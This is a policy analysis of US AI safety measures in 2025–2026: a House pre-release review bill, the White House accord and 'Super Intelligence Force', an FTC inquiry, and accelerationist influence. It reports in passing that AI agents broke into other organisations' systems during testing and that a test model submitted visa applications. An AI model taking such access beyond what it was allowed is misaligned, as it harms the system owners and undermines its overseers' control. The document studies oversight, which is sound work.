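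That rule also creates a risk, because the NSA would have at most 60 days for each model. If several companies submitted large models at once, the agency could run short of staff, and a dangerous model could be released before it finished its review. Mandatory review would therefore need a budget large enough to keep up with the industry, while the voluntary system can avoid that expense by examining fewer models. The bill also leaves the NSA as the judge of each model. An administration that wanted to punish a company could do more harm with the power to recommend changes before release than with a request the company may refuse.

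Gottheimer said the bill "isn't about stopping AI or stifling innovation", according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. The bill went to two House committees, Energy and Commerce and Intelligence, with less than two months left in the session, so its sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce it in January. Senate negotiators have discussed a broader alternative that would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Their draft would also override state AI laws, the issue that has divided Congress over earlier AI bills.

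## The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The June order dealt mainly with what customers or criminals might do with a powerful model. During the summer of 2026, AI agents from several companies entered other organisations' computer systems without permission during training or testing. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. An Anthropic engineer also resigned with a warning about the dangers of AI, and Trump then made a series of policy changes, according to the Associated Press. On 29 September he signed an accord with six technology companies and an order changing the government's word for AI. Five days later he announced a task force whose jobs include carrying out the accord.

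### The new official term

Executive Order 14434 directs agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI", as far as the law allows. A week earlier Trump had told the United Nations that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*.

Under the order, SI covers the same systems as AI does in existing law, namely machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set. This includes programs that recommend films. Outside government, "superintelligence" usually means a system far more capable than any human, and fear of such systems motivates many calls for AI safety rules. Officials who use the word for all AI will need another term to discuss that danger.

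The effects so far are clerical, since older regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording. But the order gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days (until 28 November) to propose a legal definition of SI. A new definition could affect the laws behind NIST's work on AI standards, according to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*. In a poll cited by Crowell & Moring, 53% preferred the term "artificial intelligence" and 9% preferred "super intelligence".

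### One page, six companies

Six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump: Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The heads of Microsoft and AMD, executives from Palantir and the Amazon founder Jeff Bezos attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The five companies that had agreed to let CAISI test their models include Microsoft but not Meta or Nvidia.

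Each company promised four "layers of controls and audits". The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces most of the wording. In summary, the layers are:

1. *Internal controls.* The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend) during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also makes sure that its models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
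2. *An internal team.* Employees check that the controls, monitoring and detection work, and that the company fixes any problems.
3. *An external auditor or evaluator.* An independent outsider assesses whether the same controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended".
4. *A board committee.* Independent directors oversee the work, receive reports from the internal team and the auditor, and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

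The promise about hacking is a direct response to the summer's breaches. The accord also goes further than the June order by covering training.

An auditor who asks whether controls operate as intended compares them only with the company's own intentions, whereas a financial auditor compares a company's accounts with rules the company did not write. If a company plans to check one in every hundred of its agents' sessions and does so, it passes, even if one in a hundred is far too few.

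The signatories promised to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, which may lead to common rules. Until then, each company can choose its own auditor and testing method, because the accord does not create a government-appointed auditor or specify how to test, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. The one-page text also sets no deadline for appointing the auditor or the committee, does not require companies to publish anything and includes no penalty. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but ignoring it would not break any law.

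The accord's signatories accept that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law as the technology evolves. Crowell & Moring does not read this as support for legislation now. Biden also relied on voluntary safety commitments, which he obtained from similar companies in July and September 2023. AI agents had not yet broken into other companies' systems, so the case for going beyond voluntary commitments was weaker then.

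The accord's coverage is also limited. The signatories wrote that every company training and deploying frontier models should have such controls. Few companies train these models but many deploy them, and it is unclear whether any of the deployers will follow the accord.

### What happens when an auditor finds a serious failing

Suppose an auditor discovers, three weeks before a company plans to launch a model, that the company's monitoring would not notice an agent leaving its test environment. The auditor's report would reach the company's executives, its internal team and the board committee. The accord does not entitle anyone else to the report. CAISI, the NSA and customers would not automatically see it, nor would the other five signatories, which may have the same weakness.

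The directors have the most power to act. They can insist on a repair and, under ordinary company law, can usually delay a launch or replace the chief executive. How freely they would use that power depends on who controls the company. At Meta, Zuckerberg holds most of the shareholder votes, so the directors who oversee the controls depend on him for their seats. The accord sets no deadline for repairs and does not require a company to hold a model back until it has made them, so a company could launch on schedule and promise to fix the monitoring later.

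The auditor can repeat the warning or resign. Going public would probably breach a confidentiality agreement and drive away other clients. According to the Associated Press, companies can also limit evaluators' access or stop using them, so an auditor who wants to keep working has a reason to be tactful.

Federal officials could act only if they learned of the failing another way, such as from a whistleblower or the company itself. They might then ask for a delay, as they did with GPT-5.6, or issue an export control order, as they did against Anthropic's models in June. Several states require developers to report critical incidents, and Illinois requires safety audits, according to Crowell & Moring. But an auditor may find a weakness before it causes an incident, when a warning is most useful and a duty to report incidents is least likely to apply.

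### Who runs the Super Intelligence Force

At the signing Trump said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety. What he announced on 4 October, on his social network Truth Social, was a "Super Intelligence Force" under four officials. It answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026). The leaders divided the work at their first meeting, as CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reports, and Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* gives their backgrounds:

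| Leader | Position and background | Work in the Force |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton, chair | Director of national intelligence; chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in Trump's first term | Putting the accord into practice, with Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director |
| Andrew Ferguson | Chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Law enforcement and responsibility |
| Emil Michael | Defence under secretary for research and engineering; former Uber executive | Incident reporting and response |
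| Scott Kupor | Head of the federal personnel office; former managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz | Critical infrastructure |

None of the four runs CAISI or the Commerce Department. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are also members, and David Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside government, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

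Trump did not explain what powers the Force would have when he announced it, as The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* noted. The Force adopted its charter at its first meeting, on 15 October, starting a 120-day period for its work, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. By the end of that period, on 12 February 2027, the Force must give Trump a report on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from excessive regulation.

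### Incident reports and the risk study

The charter reportedly raises the question of whether the law should require AI developers to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to get round safeguards. Such a law would bring back a duty to report, though Biden's covered training plans and test results.

For now, Michael's committee is to design a system for companies to give early warnings of such events. The Force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. In the week of the first meeting, the four leaders told companies that "delayed notification" and inadequate corrective action would "not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). But the leaders announced no new rules, so a company cannot tell how many days it has before a notification counts as delayed. The guidance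 on agent incidents that NIST and two security agencies published on 16 October is voluntary, so it does not require anyone to report either.

The Force also asked the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology for a study of AI risks in three areas:

- cybersecurity and critical infrastructure
- biosecurity and technology with both civilian and military uses
- "model control and accountability"

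The last item is a notable change, because Lutnick did not name loss of control among the risks he gave CAISI in 2025.

Clayton told CNBC that Sacks would lead the study. Because Sacks had earlier warned about overzealous testing, readers may trust the study more if it shows how the evidence was weighed, particularly for risks judged to be small.

The Force has so far produced a charter, three committees, a working group on the accord, the request for a study and the warning to companies. It did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to the White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. No reporting system, risk study or recommendation is yet known to be public. Its main report is not due until February, so it is too early to call the Force a failure.

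### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

On 30 September, the day after the signing, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, so the accord did not prompt it.

The FTC enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices and shares responsibility for competition law with the Justice Department. It can demand documents and testimony, and a company that refuses can end up in court. The accord does not compel companies to provide either. Clayton told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing involving AI, which implies he expects to rely on existing law, at least at first.

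The inquiry and the accord could reinforce each other. A company that publicly promises outside audits and never arranges them may be deceiving its customers, and the FTC has long brought similar cases over broken privacy promises. This is the closest the accord comes to having a penalty, but it would be a weak one. It is hard to prove that a company broke a promise containing a word like "robust", and a first offence usually leads to an order, with fines only if the company then violates it.

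The FTC's powers suit false claims about a product's security, but they are a poor fit for a model that could help someone design a pathogen, since the company may have deceived nobody and no consumer has yet been harmed. The main federal law against hacking requires intent, which is difficult to prove when nobody told an AI agent to break in.

Ferguson leads both the FTC and the Force's committee on law enforcement. This could help investigators learn quickly about incidents that companies report to Michael's committee, but it could also make companies less willing to report them. It also puts the head of the inquiry on a task force that answers to a president who has praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing".

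Competition law is a separate difficulty. Rivals who meet regularly to agree on standards can be accused of collusion, and plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to "pace" development, according to Crowell & Moring. Safety standards can be lawful, but companies' lawyers may advise against any agreement that would delay a product, even though such agreements might achieve the most.

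### The case for self-policing

Trump argues that government regulation would slow the United States in its competition with China, and that the companies understand their complex models and know they have to police themselves. Zuckerberg called the accord a starting point for industry-wide standards and expects several layers of audits and reviews to give people more confidence that the technology will work as intended.

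Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that he regards speed as a safeguard, because falling behind would expose the country to adversaries with better AI. He expects oversight to develop through discussion, as it did when banks worked on risk models with the Federal Reserve and the SEC.

The argument from speed has some force for foreign threats but not for accidents like the one that led to the accord, in which the danger came from the leading American companies' own agents. The comparison with finance is weaker still, because the Federal Reserve can send examiners into a bank and penalise it. The SEC, which Clayton led from 2017, once tried voluntary supervision of the largest investment banks. Its chairman at the time, Christopher Cox, ended the programme during the 2008 financial crisis and concluded that voluntary regulation does not work.

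A better defence of the accord is that it was available immediately, while Congress had passed no law on frontier models by the autumn of 2026. Six rivals made the same promises in public, so each has less reason to fear that spending on controls will put it at a disadvantage. The promises also give employees and directors something to cite when they think their company is cutting corners.

### The critics' case

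Critics mainly object that nobody outside the companies checks compliance. In November the Associated Press reported that the administration had not said how it would monitor the accord. By contrast, the AP noted, government researchers crash-test cars, publish the results and set national standards. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice argued that letting the companies police themselves, without defining the government's role in testing, weakens independent checks. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology non-profit, asked what role remains for government testers if the largest companies hire their own evaluators.

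Democrats in Congress made similar complaints about the Force. Lori Trahan said it lacked a durable strategy backed by Congress, and Josh Gottheimer questioned whether it would produce concrete protections or serve as a public relations exercise.

Clayton and Cairncross are responsible for monitoring the accord. Clayton said the Force had set out "a protocol and a path" for ensuring that companies implement it. But the protocol is not public, and the accord does not require companies to answer questions from Clayton or Cairncross. Outsiders cannot tell whether all six companies have appointed an auditor and a board committee. The White House could settle that by publishing the names, which would not help a hacker or a foreign government.

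Congress has been considering the FRONTIER Act, which contains many of the accord's principles, including internal risk management, strong corporate governance and independent outside evaluation. If its sponsors reintroduce it in the next Congress, the six companies will have to decide whether to support making their promises law.

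## How far accelerationists shaped these measures

A surviving safety measure is evidence of a limit to accelerationist influence only if accelerationists wanted to end it. None of them is known to have opposed AI Forge, for instance, so its existence is not evidence of how much power they have. Similarly, OSTP left laboratories without a settled DNA rule for 18 months, but no accelerationist is known to have asked for the delay, so it is not evidence of their influence. That influence is best judged from the few cases in which an accelerationist stated a preference and other officials wanted something else. The best documented of these is the review of models before release.

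### What the advisers and investors said

David Sacks has spoken most often. In May 2025, while he was Trump's adviser on AI and crypto, he discussed AI risk on All-In, the podcast he co-hosts. He called widespread job loss and the loss of human control "legitimate things to worry about", but thought companies were hyping them far beyond the evidence. One of his examples was Anthropic's warning that AI could help people make biological weapons, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an article on a partisan site that takes his side. That August he argued that humans were still in control of the technology, as Lichtenberg (2025) reported in *Trump’s AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’ debate*. By October he was accusing Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning lobbying for rules that smaller competitors could not afford, as Nolan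 (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*.

Sacks has been most specific about government review of AI models before release. On 8 June 2026, six days after Trump signed the order, he warned in an interview that "an FDA for AI" could cost the United States its lead over China, as reported in Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*. He also described Anthropic's Mythos as "at the level of a cyber weapon" and said he was open to evidence of real problems. In August he attacked a proposed regulator as a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, answered that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation.

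As public alarm grew in September, Sacks said that developers were responsible for safety and that the fear was "becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Two days later he suggested that someone had "orchestrated" the resignation of Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher whose warning had helped to start the alarm (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). After the Democrats won the midterm elections, he predicted that they would create a federal department of AI with power over releases, which he thought would lead to "a surveillance and censorship state" (quoted in Freedom Bunker, 2026, *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet*).

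Sacks therefore accepts that some dangers are real, but he objects to making companies wait for a public body's approval. He even worries about a form of loss of control, and has said his biggest fear is a company training a superintelligence to see itself as a being with moral status, free to reject human instructions. He blames that danger on how Anthropic trains its models, and he has not proposed that the government check for it.

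Sriram Krishnan said less in public. In September 2025 he described the AI race as a contest over the whole "stack" of chips, models and applications, and wanted most of the world to use the American stack, according to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025). However, he played a central part in writing the AI Action Plan, and in May 2026 he helped broker the agreements that gave the government early access to models from Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to The Next Web's *Trump’s top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down*.

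The record is much thinner for Marc Andreessen and the people who call themselves e/acc. There is no well-documented statement by any of them on CAISI, DNA screening, interpretability research, chip sales or the June order. Andreessen's 2023 manifesto, with its attack on "risk management", suggests that he would dislike most government testing, but he wrote it before any of these decisions. Claims about what accelerationists wanted therefore rest largely on two men:

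| Measure | What Sacks and Krishnan said or did | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's testing | Sacks warned against overzealous testing but signed the plan that gave CAISI more of it; Krishnan helped to broker new agreements | Kept, with five companies instead of two |
| Biosecurity | Sacks thought Anthropic had sensationalised the danger, but signed a plan that called for compulsory DNA screening in funded research | A stricter rule, late and not yet in full effect |
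| Interpretability research | No known comment on the programme; Sacks signed the plan that proposed it | Funded competition, no visible awards |
| Chip sales | Krishnan wanted most of the world on American technology; Sacks signed a plan that called for stricter enforcement | Easier licences in January 2026, new limits on rented chips in November |
| Pre-release review | Sacks opposed compulsory approval and objected to a 90-day voluntary review | Voluntary, up to 30 days |

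Sacks's signature on the plan is weaker evidence of his views than a speech would be, because Michael Kratsios and Marco Rubio also signed it and he may have cared little about some of its 103 recommendations. But he was in a position to object to any item he thought harmful, and no objection to these items is on record.

### What they won

Sacks had his clearest success on 21 May 2026, after leaving his White House post. Kratsios, the staff secretary Will Scharf and Sean Cairncross had briefed him on the draft order, and he had indicated that he could accept it. Late the night before the signing, he objected that a voluntary review could become compulsory in practice and that a later administration could abuse it. In the morning he called Trump without telling even his own staff, according to Politico and Washington Post reporting cited in The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after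 last-minute calls*. Trump cancelled the ceremony while some invited executives were travelling to Washington.

The Washington Post also reported calls from Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Musk denied it, and Meta said Zuckerberg had spoken to Trump only after the cancellation, according to Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*. The account of Sacks's call is firmer because Politico attributed it to a senior White House official. It is also consistent with Trump's own explanation that he feared the order "could've been a blocker", reported by Gold and Holmes (2026) in *White House postpones executive order on AI*.

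Sacks's influence on the order is easy to overstate. Tech Times' *Trump AI Executive Order Signed* (2026) reports that an Axios source credited him and Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council, with the signed order's shorter window, voluntary framework and ban on licensing. But the leaked May draft was already voluntary and ruled out compulsory licensing. He may have won those two points earlier in the drafting, since officials had considered pre-clearance at the start of May. The main known change between the cancelled order and the signed one was the cut in the window from 90 days to 30. Some companies had asked for 14 days, so the final figure was much closer to theirs than to the one security officials wanted.

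A similar fight followed in August. The White House circulated a draft order to create a self-regulatory organisation for developers of the most advanced models, then let it stall, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Supporters compared the idea to FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. This was the proposal Sacks called a DMV. He argued that the "self" in its name was a "fig leaf", because the body would report to the government and approve models before release. Nobody has publicly shown that he stopped it, but he had less reason to oppose the September accord, which let companies choose their own auditors and did not require anyone's approval.

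The looser chip sales of January 2026 are harder to credit to accelerationists. They fit Krishnan's argument for spreading American technology, but he spoke of most of the world, which does not require selling to China. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Jeffrey Kessler of BIS made the public case, and Trump wanted a share of the money. Someone who wanted American AI to advance as fast as possible could have opposed the sales, because the factories that make these chips were already short of capacity. The policy looks more like a success for Nvidia. According to *AI #196*, an issue of thezvi's weekly newsletter, Huang left Nvidia in mid-November, and by Thanksgiving Trump had intervened to reinstate him after the stock market fell.

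### Where they compromised or went along

Sacks was able to shorten the review but did not prevent it. Less than two weeks after Sacks's call, Trump signed an order that kept the classified threshold, the early access and the role for the NSA. The November rule on rented chips went further against the accelerationists' stated reasoning. By Krishnan's account of the race, a Chinese company renting Nvidia chips in Malaysia would be a gain because it is using American technology, but BIS now treats large-scale use of that kind as a danger. But neither Sacks nor Krishnan is known to have fought the rule, so it may not have been adopted over anyone's objections.

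Accelerationists went along with or helped the measures on testing agreements, research and DNA screening. The most surprising case is the order of 12 June that led Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. Sacks defended it the next day and said the ball was "in Anthropic's court", though a consistent opponent of state interference might have been expected to object to the most forceful federal action against any AI release. He may have thought the security danger was real. He had also spent a year attacking Anthropic, so his support doesn't show that he would have accepted the same treatment of another developer.

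### The departures of Sacks and Krishnan

Sacks left his post on 26 March 2026 because he had reached the 130-day limit for special government employees, according to *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (Mitchell, 2026). He became co-chair, with Kratsios, of the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology, whose members include Zuckerberg. Krishnan announced on 6 June that he would leave at the end of the month and gave no reason, according to *White House AI policy adviser Krishnan to leave position* (Dawn, 2026). He planned to found an AI policy institution and keep advising the White House from outside. Neither departure is known to have followed a defeat over policy.

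By mid-June influence had moved to a wider group, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Howard Lutnick led on the Anthropic dispute. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had become a trusted contact for companies, and Chief of Staff Susie Wiles had listened to his concerns about what Mythos could do to banks. Baasch continued the work of Sacks and Krishnan.

The dates make the departures look decisive at first:

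- *Before 26 March 2026*: the administration dropped the Diffusion Rule, eased sales of the H20 and H200, narrowed CAISI's instructions and published the Action Plan.
- *Between the two departures*: CAISI signed three new agreements, Trump cancelled one review order and signed another, and BIS issued its order against Anthropic.
- *After June*: the agencies finished the review framework, six companies signed the accord, and the government issued guidance on agent incidents, the DNA policy and the rule on rented chips.

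Most of the tightening came after Sacks left. But Anthropic announced Mythos in April, within weeks of his exit, so the timing doesn't show how much was due to his departure and how much to the model. The May telephone call also shows that he still had access to Trump. By contrast, the new testing agreements came while Krishnan was in office and with his help. The departures probably mattered most to the drafting. Officials got a 90-day review almost to signature, which would have been harder with Sacks still in office.

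### Did accelerationists have little influence?

If accelerationists had been weak, officials would have adopted measures over their objections, and the texts would barely reflect their preferences. The 90-day draft partly fits this pattern, because it got as far as the day before a ceremony, with invitations already sent. The November chip rule also partly fits, because the Treasury and the National Security Council directed it.

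The events of 21 May count heavily against this explanation. A former official stopped a presidential order with a phone call, and its replacement suited him better. No measure adopted since January 2025 gives an agency general power to hold back a model that fails a test, the power Sacks has opposed most consistently.

Trump may already have agreed with Sacks that delay was bad, since he had revoked Biden's order on his first day. If so, the call only reminded him of his own view, and accelerationists have less independent power than the episode suggests. They would still have considerable influence, because the president would be on their side.

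### A security exception

Accelerationists may also have made security part of their own view, supporting work on hacking, weapons and Chinese models while opposing rules about other harms. This is the best explanation for the measures of 2025. Sacks signed the Action Plan, which included tests for national security risks and biosecurity items, nine months before Mythos. His description of Mythos as a cyber weapon and his defence of the order against Anthropic also fit this explanation.

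Sacks had conceded more on hacking than on any other subject, but he still stopped the May 2026 draft order that dealt with it. He was willing to let the government find out what a model can do, but not to let it delay the model's release. Most of the record fits this distinction. Measures that only gathered information passed without a fight, while the 90-day review and the proposed regulator could both have delayed a product.

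Rivalry with China does not show which explanation is right, because every side appeals to it. Sacks put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". His estimate was reasonable, since CAISI had measured a gap of about eight months to DeepSeek V4 Pro in May. By his estimate, a 90-day review would use up between a third and half of the lead, but only if American developers stopped work during it. In practice a company can use a finished model internally and train the next one while officials test the first, so each public release would come 90 days later but the delays would not add up. The company would lose revenue for three months, but the research lead would shrink by much less than three months. Officials who want tighter chip controls also cite the race with China, as does Senator Ted Budd when he defends CAISI's reports.

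### Rival factions

The administration also contained people with other priorities. If their bargaining shaped the measures, we would expect compromises, public quarrels and rules that reflect whichever office was in charge, and all three occurred. A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* described the 30-day window as a compromise between national security and anti-regulation factions. Bessent and Cairncross clashed in June because Cairncross thought the Treasury was too involved and Bessent's allies thought Cairncross was too slow. In November BIS published a chip rule that other departments had directed, ten months after it had loosened sales itself.

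Congress and the Republicans outside the White House had a smaller effect. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, attributed CAISI's survival in 2025 partly to bipartisan support among lawmakers, in a statement that MacKenzie quoted. Carson had campaigned to keep the centre, so he had reason to credit his allies, but Congress did fund it. In 2026 Republicans backed several stricter proposals. Nathaniel Moran of Texas joined Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, on a bill that would let the homeland security secretary order AI products shut down. John Thune and Ted Cruz negotiated with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a power to block unsafe models. None of these proposals had become law by early December, and there is little evidence that populist Republicans as a group shaped any of the adopted measures.

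Factional conflict explains the compromises well but not their timing. The NSA, the Treasury and the National Security Council already existed in 2025, when the administration was removing AI rules, so something must have made their arguments more persuasive in 2026.

### Companies that wanted light federal testing

Developers had reasons to want some federal testing, which helps them with their models and gives them an answer to critics. If they had shaped the measures, the tests would be voluntary and confidential, and no agency could use them to stop a launch. CAISI's agreements closely fit that description, and the accord is even lighter. Anthropic publicly welcomed the June order on the day Trump signed it, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*.

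The companies disagreed, however. OpenAI's Chris Lehane broadly supported the original draft, with its 90-day period, while others wanted two weeks. This disagreement is also a problem for Sacks's theory of regulatory capture. If rules mainly protect large companies from small ones, Meta and Musk's company should have favoured the review, yet both reportedly opposed it. The theory has more support from officials' decision to preview the finished framework to large developers but not smaller ones.

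Company preferences cannot explain the government's harshest actions. Anthropic did not want BIS to cut off its foreign users, OpenAI disliked the limited launch of GPT-5.6, and cloud providers that rent chips to Chinese customers gained nothing from the November rule. The industry could accept light testing in calm periods, but officials went further when they were alarmed.

### New capabilities and incidents

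New measures in 2026 generally followed soon after particular events and addressed the danger each had exposed, as would be expected if shocks drove policy. Mythos appeared in April, new testing agreements followed in May, and in June Trump signed an order whose review covers only hacking, the ability that had made Mythos alarming. Amazon took its concerns about Anthropic's safeguards to Bessent in June, and BIS acted against the models soon afterwards. The September accord and the October guidance both dealt with break-ins by AI agents, which had occurred that summer. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reported in May that officials who had mocked fears of AI were beginning to reconsider because of one new model.

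Shocks do not explain the administration's 2025 decisions. The DNA order, the renaming of CAISI and the Action Plan all came before Mythos, and no shock preceded the easing of limits on H200 sales. However, DeepSeek's sudden popularity in January 2025 probably encouraged the tests of Chinese models.

The security exception best explains which measures survived in 2025, and shocks best explain when the government acted in 2026. Neither explains why the responses were so mild. An alarming hacking model could as easily have led to a licensing bill as to a 30-day invitation. It led to the invitation because Sacks had access to Trump, Trump himself disliked delay, and companies preferred to volunteer. Accelerationists had little control over whether the government responded to a shock but a good deal over how much it could demand.

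### The case that the measures are token

The binding federal rules in this area mostly apply to scientists who buy DNA and companies that export chips, not to AI developers. A developer can legally decline CAISI's tests, the June review and the accord. CAISI has little money, and its directors have not stayed long (NDTV, *US AI Safety Agency Head Chris Fall Resigns After Three Months*). Outsiders cannot see what the review or the accord has achieved. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) described even the June order, the administration's main new measure, as hands-off.

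The concessions also support this view. When a proposal threatened to slow a launch, officials shortened it, as with the 90-day window, or let it stall, as with the self-regulatory organisation. The measures that remained placed little burden on the companies. On this reading, they let an administration that favours speed point to safety work without slowing launches.

The government's interventions may have been arbitrary, but they changed what companies did, as the limited launch of GPT-5.6 and the withdrawal of Fable 5 showed. A government that only wanted to appear concerned about safety would have had little reason to intervene in either release.

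### The case for a real turn

In February 2025 JD Vance told the Paris summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. By June 2026 the administration was asking for early access to frontier models and had forced two of them offline. Axios called the May agreements a "sharp change" from a policy of innovation without guardrails, and Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, judged the June order similarly. The measures, which had focused on weapons and hackers, also came to cover AI that acts against its operators' wishes.

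Voluntary measures can also have more force than their wording suggests. A&O Shearman advised that the review might prove close to compulsory, because a developer that refused would risk damage to its reputation and closer scrutiny by security officials. Sacks's emergency call to the president is further evidence, since he is unlikely to have made it about a measure he thought meaningless. He feared that the voluntary process would become compulsory, which is what supporters of regulation hope for. By the autumn, senators from both parties were negotiating over a power to require it.

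This case is weakest on whether the measures will last. The administration created nearly all the measures that affect AI developers by order, request or agreement, and it used those tools unevenly. It also changed course after particular scares, so a quiet year could weaken its will to continue. Trump could cancel the June review as quickly as he cancelled its first draft, and the companies could then decide which models the government sees.
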